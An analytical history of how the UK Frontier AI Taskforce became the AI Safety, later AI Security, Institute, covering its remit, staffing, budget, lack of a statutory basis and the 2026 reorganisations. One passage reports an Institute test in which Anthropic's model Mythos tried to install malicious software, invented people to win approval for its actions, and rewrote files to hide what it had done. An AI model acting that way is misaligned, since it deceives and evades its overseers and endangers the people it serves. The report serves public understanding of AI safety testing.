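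## The change into the AI Safety Institute and what its later work shows

Hogarth had chaired the Taskforce for less than five months when ministers decided to make it permanent. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He repeated Hogarth's argument against letting companies judge the safety of their own AI, and added that only governments could properly assess the dangers to national security.

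Sunak said that only the developers were testing AI for safety. This was an exaggeration, since ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners, had also done so. A week later the UK government wrote, more accurately, that a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, that most of this work took place inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

In the speech, Sunak also explained why Britain would test models before passing laws about them. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". On this view, the Institute's job was to gather the knowledge needed to write good rules. The argument for waiting should therefore weaken as the Institute learns more, though Sunak did not say how much knowledge would be enough.

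The government launched the Institute on 2 November and set out its terms in a policy paper, CP 960, which Donelan presented to Parliament. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI welcomed it the same day, as did senior figures from Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The United States and Singapore agreed to work with it on testing. Germany was cooler and said it was "interestedly taking notice". The UK government collected these statements in its press release. They are good evidence that the Institute began with the industry's goodwill, but goodwill is easy to express on a launch day, and none of the companies used its statement to promise access to a particular model.

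### The Institute's functions and limits

Ministers gave the Institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In CP 960 they set out three functions:

- evaluating advanced AI systems
- carrying out basic research on AI safety
- helping governments, companies, researchers and the public exchange information

The evaluations would at first cover the help AI could give criminals and weapon-makers, its effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. The Taskforce had worked on all four subjects before the summit, so the Institute inherited its programme of tests as well as its staff.

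Ministers wanted the Institute to research problems that companies and universities were neglecting. Their examples included secure ways to fine-tune a model with sensitive data and ways to search training data for bias. They also wanted it to work out which claims an evaluation can support, which the Taskforce's ten-minute demonstrations had not settled.

The third function differed most from the Taskforce's earlier work. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI companies can tell one another, and ministers thought the Institute could act as a trusted intermediary between them. The Institute would also house the secretariat for a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, written by a group of academics under Yoshua Bengio. Sunak had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Like the panel's reports,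 Bengio's would describe existing research without recommending policies.

The government also wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If its researchers found that an unreleased model gave real help to someone planning a biological attack, they could warn the company and tell ministers, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Ministers hoped companies would act when governments identified a risk, but described no consequence for a company that did nothing.

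In her letter to the House of Lords committee that day, Donelan gave an additional reason for doing the most sensitive tests inside government. They required secret knowledge and could have "legal ramifications for private actors". For example, a private laboratory that collected information about weapons to mark a chatbot's answers might break the law. This is a strong argument for a public testing body, but it doesn't settle whether that body should have any power over companies.

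### Where the Taskforce's work went

CP 960 divided the Taskforce's work between the Institute and DSIT. The Institute took the safety research and evaluations, along with the research team, Hogarth as chair and the External Advisory Board. DSIT kept the other two parts of the original remit, public-sector uses and British capability, as "policy functions".

| Part of the Taskforce | From November 2023 | After July 2026 |
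|---|---|---|
| Safety research and evaluations | AI Safety Institute, inside DSIT | AI Security Institute, assigned to the Cabinet Office |
| New uses of AI in the public sector | Policy function in DSIT; much of the practical work went to Cabinet Office units | Cabinet Office |
| British capability in AI | Policy function in DSIT | AI strategy in the Cabinet Office; investment fund shared with the business department |

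The division mostly made official what had happened over the summer, when Hogarth concentrated on testing and the public-service pilots were no longer publicly visible. It was a sensible way to protect a small research team from unrelated work. But the functions that stayed behind lost their connection to a body with a well-known chair and direct access to Downing Street, and ministers did not announce a new deadline for the promised pilots.

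The public-sector work continued mainly in the AI incubator and the Central Digital and Data Office. Ministers decided against a sovereign language model in May 2024, and the next large commitment to British AI capability, a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, did not launch until April 2026. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the fund invests in domestic firms such as Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. It is five times the size of the Taskforce's original budget and supports companies rather than a national model.

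When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he brought much of the old remit back together. He abolished DSIT and moved AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and press coverage that month. The Cabinet Office now shares governance of the Sovereign AI Fund with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The three tasks that ministers separated in 2023 are therefore close together in government again, although nothing suggests that the Institute's researchers will go back to working on public services.

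### Staff and money since 2023

By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, twice as many partners as the Taskforce had. By September 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the Mint opinion column *AI oversight*. They had come from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many had taken a pay cut.

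Since the Taskforce probably ended with no more than 20 researchers, at least four in five of these people must have joined later. The Taskforce deserves credit for starting the team, but its successor hired the people who did most of the work the Institute is known for. The pay cuts do suggest that Hogarth's original appeal to "mission" still attracted people as the team grew.

CP 960 promised to fund the Institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for that much public money. It did not say what that level was. The government mentioned the initial £100 million in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily have expected £100 million a year.

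The actual figure seems to be lower. Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave the Institute £240 million in 2025. That is about three and a half times the annual budget, so it was most likely meant to cover several years. An Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, gives the budget of the Institute's American counterpart as about $10 million, or one-eighth of the British figure. That fits Mint's number, though both may have come from the same source.

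In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million for the Institute, enough for almost two years at its current rate of spending. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with growing concern about AI and cyber-attacks after security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute also had priority access to the national supercomputers for AI research, which the Taskforce had largely lacked.

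### From safety to security

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD, which dates the change to January in its database of AI policies, says the mandate grew from the original work on frontier models to also cover AI-enabled cyber-attacks, offensive uses of AI and deliberate misuse.

The change was smaller than this suggests. In 2023 ministers had already put cyber-crime, chemical and biological science, disinformation and weapons first on their list of subjects for evaluation, and had written that "both AI safety and security are in scope". They used "security" to mean protecting AI systems from theft and attack. The new name refers more to protecting the country from what people do with AI, which Hogarth had made the Taskforce's emphasis in its first weeks.

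The Institute also continued to study AI's effects on society. It ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*. The 2023 plan listed persuasion twice, as a tool for malicious users and as a possible harm to the public, so this research could have belonged under either name.

### Two tests from 2026

In a recent study, the AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in the skills needed for cyber-attacks. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

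The gap matters because a company can monitor how people use a closed model and cut off a criminal, but nobody can do that when the criminal runs an open model on their own computer. If the estimate is right, defenders have roughly half a year after the first closed model gains a dangerous skill before an open model has it too. The trend is less certain than the gap because the two ranges overlap, the newer range is based on only two recent models, and models with similar test scores may not be equally useful in a real attack.

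The Taskforce's microbiology test in 2023 was a simpler version of this kind of work. Both studies compare models over time, which makes them more useful than a single dramatic result. A minister or a bank might ask how long they have to prepare, and the later study also addresses that question.

In the Institute's other, much more alarming test, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invent people to persuade others to approve its actions, and rewrite files to hide what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Nobody had specifically told it to do these things, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The Institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly without explicit prompting.

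This goes further than Apollo's trading experiment, in which the researchers supplied the motive. But it is a secondhand report of one exercise, with no success rate.

Eastern Eye also reports that the Institute's researchers work with versions of models from which they have removed many of the public restrictions. The Taskforce's staff probably had little more than public access in 2023, so they could hardly have run the Mythos exercise, however skilled they were.

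The Institute's deeper access still depends on other people's permission. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Institute wrote that month that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Narayan said the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He added that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

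This gives only weak support to the case for a sovereign British model, the part of the remit that the Taskforce dropped, because owning such a model would not have entitled anyone to test an American one. At most, owning one might have given ministers something to offer in return for access.

### The chair, and the lack of a law

Hogarth was still chair of the Institute after Burnham's reorganisation, when Raconteur reported his warning that civil servants leave if governments reorganise them at random. Jade Leung, whom the Taskforce had introduced in its last progress report, became vice-chair in September 2026. At the same time, she gave up her full-time jobs as the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two directors, de Zoete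 and Burnikell, now lead the staff and signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

The Institute appears to have no basis in an Act of Parliament. Sunak created it by announcement, and its website describes it as a directorate, which is an internal division of a ministry. This explains how Burnham could move it to another department on his own authority. A later Prime Minister could shrink or close it in much the same way. (At the end of November 2026 the website still placed it in DSIT, four months after Burnham had abolished that department, so the move may have been incomplete or the page out of date.)

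In November 2023 ministers turned the Taskforce into the Institute in a single day, without changing its legal position. Only the promise of funding to 2030 made the new body more permanent than the old one, and that promise was conditional and could not bind a later government. A body established by its own law would be harder to close, but it would have taken longer to set up.

MPs have begun to press for legislation. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute in *Guardrails for growth* as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, or action when a company disagreed with the government about a risk. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop a dangerous release.

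Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee recommended that a separate regulator, rather than the Institute, have the power to demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a model's deployment. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks the country should accept.

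This would preserve the distinction that ministers drew in CP 960, which is worth keeping in practice because a company's engineers will probably speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. But a regulator needs experts too. If it hired its own, it would compete with the Institute for the few people who can do this work. If it relied on the Institute's experts, companies might start to treat the testers as part of the regulator anyway.

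Sunak had argued that Parliament should wait because it could not regulate what nobody understood. After three years of public testing, the committee's MPs thought they understood enough to ask for a bill in the next session.

### Did other countries copy it?

According to the OECD, the Institute served as the model for similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. These bodies later joined an international network, so they have much in common, but probably only some of them copied Britain.

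The claim is weakest for the United States. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* describes both countries announcing their institutes around the same summit, and on 2 November the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two would work "in lockstep". Sunak had announced the British institute only a week earlier, so American officials must already have been making their own plans. They may still have had the Taskforce in mind, because it had been public since April.

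Some other governments built on institutions they already had, although they had more time to learn from the British example. Singapore agreed at Bletchley that its existing Infocomm Media Development Authority would work with the Institute. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, partnered with the Institute in February 2024. Canada's minister welcomed the Institute's launch by pointing to the knowledge of his country's own AI institutes.

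Others most likely copied the name and the basic idea of a public body that tests advanced models without regulating them. There is little sign that anyone copied the Taskforce's more unusual features, such as an investor as unpaid chair or a direct line to the head of government.

### How much goes back to the Taskforce

The careers of the people involved are the best evidence that the choices of 2023 mattered. The Cabinet Office credits Leung, who came from the Taskforce, with helping to build the Institute's technical research. Narayan thanked her for building the Institute into a "world leading institution". Ministers are generous when someone steps down, so the Cabinet Office's statement deserves more weight. But Leung's record supports both statements, as does Hogarth's long service as chair. Because the Taskforce decided early to hire people who could run experiments themselves, the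 Institute had leaders it would otherwise have had to find.

Turning the Taskforce into the Institute also saved time. By its third progress report, published three months after the launch, the Institute had begun testing models before their release. A new body would have needed those months to hire its first researchers.

The case for placing a start-up inside a ministry is more mixed. The researchers could work with intelligence officials and had the Prime Minister's attention, and both advantages lasted. But the arrangement exposed them to the upheaval of 2026, which Clifford called "a big mistake". He and Hogarth were not neutral observers, because they had helped to create what DSIT was losing. Their complaint is still relevant, since the Taskforce's design worked partly because its department stayed in place for three years.

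The summit deadline explains less. It forced the Taskforce to hire contractors and prepare demonstrations quickly, and it gave company heads a public occasion to offer their support. But it can only have affected research from 2026 indirectly, because by then the Institute was studying models that didn't exist at the time of the summit, with staff who had mostly joined after it.

Money and political support explain much of the rest. Three Prime Ministers from two parties kept the Institute going, and its budget allowed it to employ at least five times as many researchers as the Taskforce had. The American institute started in the same week and now has about one-eighth of the funding, but comparing the two can't show whether the money or the head start mattered more, because Britain had both.

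Critics said in 2023 that a government testing body might slow innovation or repeat what companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. The Institute's recent discoveries are fairly good evidence against the second objection, but they depended on AI models that had become capable of surprising people. The agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023 were far weaker, so even a much larger team would have had less to find.

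Faster progress has also made ministers more willing to listen. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the Institute warned that AI might come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Institute had written that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on principles for AI in 2027, when Britain leads the group, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

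The letter was the kind of advice the Taskforce was meant to make possible, from government researchers who had tested the models themselves. But its main warning was a forecast about which the Institute said it was "highly uncertain", and the forecast's accuracy will depend on what the next models can do. Burnham's use of the letter is evidence of the Institute's influence.
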